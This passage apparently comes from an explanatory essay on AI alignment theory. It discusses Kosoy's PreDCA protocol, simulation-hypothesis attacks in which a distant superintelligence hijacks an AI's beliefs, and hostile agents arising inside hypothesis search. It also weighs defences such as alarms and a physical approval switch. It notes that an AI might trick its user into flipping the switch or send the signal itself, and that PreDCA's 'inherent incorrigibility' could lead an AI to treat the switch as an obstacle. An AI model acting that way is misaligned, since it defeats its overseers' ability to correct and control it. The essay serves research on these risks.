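No proof of the conjecture seems to have appeared. About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy reported little progress on its open problems but no new problems. As of April 2026, Kosoy's most recent posts on the Alignment Forum were about online learning, bounds on how much a learning agent loses through its mistakes, and lectures on learning theory. None presented an agreement theorem. The conjecture would need to be stated exactly before it could be proved, and its conditions still rely on words such as "similar" and "sufficiently tight".

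### Attackers in the search itself

PreDCA deals with hostile agents that are part of a hypothesis. Soto asked Kosoy whether they might instead arise in the procedure that finds hypotheses. A real AI can't examine every hypothesis, so it needs shortcuts for proposing and revising them. Part of this procedure might survive because it is good at getting itself kept, whether or not it helps the AI find the truth. It could then steer the search towards a subtly wrong model of Alice.

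In a separate discussion, Soto first argued that shortcuts would only add random noise to the AI's choices, and that an AI with bad enough shortcuts would be incompetent, which is less dangerous than competently pursuing the wrong goal. Soto then accepted a commenter's objection that an imperfect search exerts selection pressure, so whatever survives it may be far from random.

Kosoy replied to Soto that the AI won't rely on shortcuts of this kind. It will use an algorithm that researchers have proved, or at least conjectured, to converge on the correct hypothesis with high probability. Researchers already have such guarantees for simpler methods, including support vector machines (a standard technique for sorting data into classes) and some learning algorithms for small environments. A program might also attack the computer it runs on. Kosoy hopes to handle this by having the AI start from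 a realistic estimate of how rarely programs do so, so that it avoids reckless computations without refusing to compute anything.

Soto accepted this answer, but another commenter objected that PreDCA then solves the problem by assuming that someone will develop an ideal learning theory. Soto agreed that a central piece was missing. The objection seems fair, because PreDCA describes what to do with hypotheses once a trustworthy search has found them, and that search is a large part of what designers lack. Soto mainly worries that the AI has to search an enormous space of hypotheses, and that keeping attackers out of it may be as hard as picking a safe AI from all possible programs.

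Another researcher doubted that programmers would have such fine control over an AI's hypotheses. Kosoy answered that programmers write the code, and that the code works well for some hypotheses and not for others. That may be true of the AI Kosoy has in mind, but it is hard to apply to a large neural network, because nobody writes or can list its hypotheses.

The same researcher asked why a clever AI couldn't invent an attack-resistant theory for itself, as Kosoy had. Kosoy thinks it might. But in an ordinary learning agent, the new theory could take the form of a hypothesis that is itself an agent, trying to gain as much weight as possible among the AI's hypotheses. The AI might then escape Mu but come under the influence of an unaligned agent it had created.

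### Keeping the AI off the subject

Designers who must build an AI before this theory is ready could try to stop the AI from thinking about simulators. Arbital recommends this for any AI that isn't fully autonomous. An AI that schedules appointments at Alice's clinic doesn't need to model what distant civilisations want. Mu's attack works through the AI's own model of Mu, so it can't affect an AI that has no such model.

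One commenter on the article thought this pretty futile for a sophisticated AI, since humans can already imagine these scenarios. The researcher who questioned Kosoy about programmers' control was more hopeful, and proposed training the AI to be averse to rebuilding its picture of the world around arguments about simulations and observers. When it notices that it is about to do so, it would stop and ask for guidance. This might be enough for an AI that helps people develop safer successors, even if it isn't for a superintelligence. Kosoy could imagine such training but didn't think it would be trivial.

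Arbital also suggests alarms that go off when the AI begins to imagine distant superintelligences working out how to hack it. An alarm or an aversion works only if the AI's reasoning is recognisably about simulators, so neither will trigger if a bad prior just makes most actions look disastrous. A designer also can't easily combine this approach with PreDCA, because an AI using PreDCA has to examine simulation hypotheses to discard them.

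### A switch on Alice's desk

The Arbital article cautions against designs in which the AI's beliefs about its surroundings are enough to cause a catastrophe. It favors a check that depends on a direct sense event, meaning a signal that people can physically send to the AI. For example, the AI might be unable to move money or copy itself to another machine unless a wire from a switch on Alice's desk carries a signal. This rule applies regardless of who the AI believes is behind the signal. Mu can send the signal to its copies, but their observations would then differ from those of the AI in Alice's office. That AI gets no signal until Alice flips the switch, so it would have to wait for her even if it were certain that it worked for Mu.

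A rule about raw inputs has the same weakness as goals based on pixels and keystrokes, which designers wanted to avoid. The AI might trick Alice into flipping the switch, or find a way to send the signal itself. The switch is therefore more useful as a limit on an AI's actions than as its goal. The designers also have to decide in advance which actions need the signal.

The switch may not fit well with PreDCA, either. Kosoy lists "inherent incorrigibility" among the protocol's main weaknesses. Once the AI is confident that it has identified its user, it defers to her only as far as doing so serves the utility function it has inferred. If it thinks it already knows what Alice wants, it may treat the switch as an obstacle. Kosoy hopes tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning will reduce this danger.

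### Learning from repeated error

In the comments on Arbital, Christiano distinguishes a weak regime from a strong one. In the weak regime, the AI makes a few errors because of its beliefs about simulations, and people correct each one, which limits the total damage. Christiano still considers this a very hard constraint to meet, because the errors can occur in every prediction system at once and last until a human intervenes. In the strong regime, the AI is perhaps 99.999% sure that it is simulated and could make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano calls this a failure of learning, because the AI should have learned that it isn't in a simulation by the hundredth time it wrongly predicted that it was.

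Whether the AI can learn that it isn't being simulated depends on what it expects a simulator to do. If it thinks Mu would visibly interfere on half of all important occasions, each one that passes without interference halves the odds that it is being simulated. Odds of 9 to 1 fall to 9 to 16 after four such occasions, and an AI that starts out 99.999% sure it is being simulated drops below 50% after 17. But if the AI expects Mu to reproduce Alice's office perfectly until the one decision Mu cares about, an uneventful day is as likely in the copy as in the real office, so it doesn't change the odds.

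A simulation hypothesis could also predict something terrible if the AI ever departs from a certain policy, as Filan pointed out to Kosoy. An AI that believes this will never depart from the policy, so it won't find out that the prediction was false.

Another commenter on Arbital asked whether the belief is an error, since a superintelligence might really run the copies. If it isn't, a process that removes only false beliefs would not remove it.

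Christiano replied that giving every observer equal weight is itself a critical learning failure, and that calling the resulting beliefs "true" or "false" presupposes too much philosophy. AIXI, for example, weighs every kind of predictor, including some simple ones that reject the simulation argument. People can debate whether AIXI would assign a probability of 50% or 99.999% to being in a simulation, but Christiano thinks they can agree that the probability wouldn't have more than twenty nines. Existing techniques probably wouldn't assign one that high either.

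The AI's confidence seems to matter less than how long Mu is willing to wait. Even at odds of 10²⁰ to 1, that confidence would drop below 50% after only 67 uneventful occasions if the AI expected interference half the time. If it expects Mu to interfere only once, no amount of ordinary experience will help. The switch on Alice's desk could still stop it, provided that the decision Mu is waiting for needs her signal.
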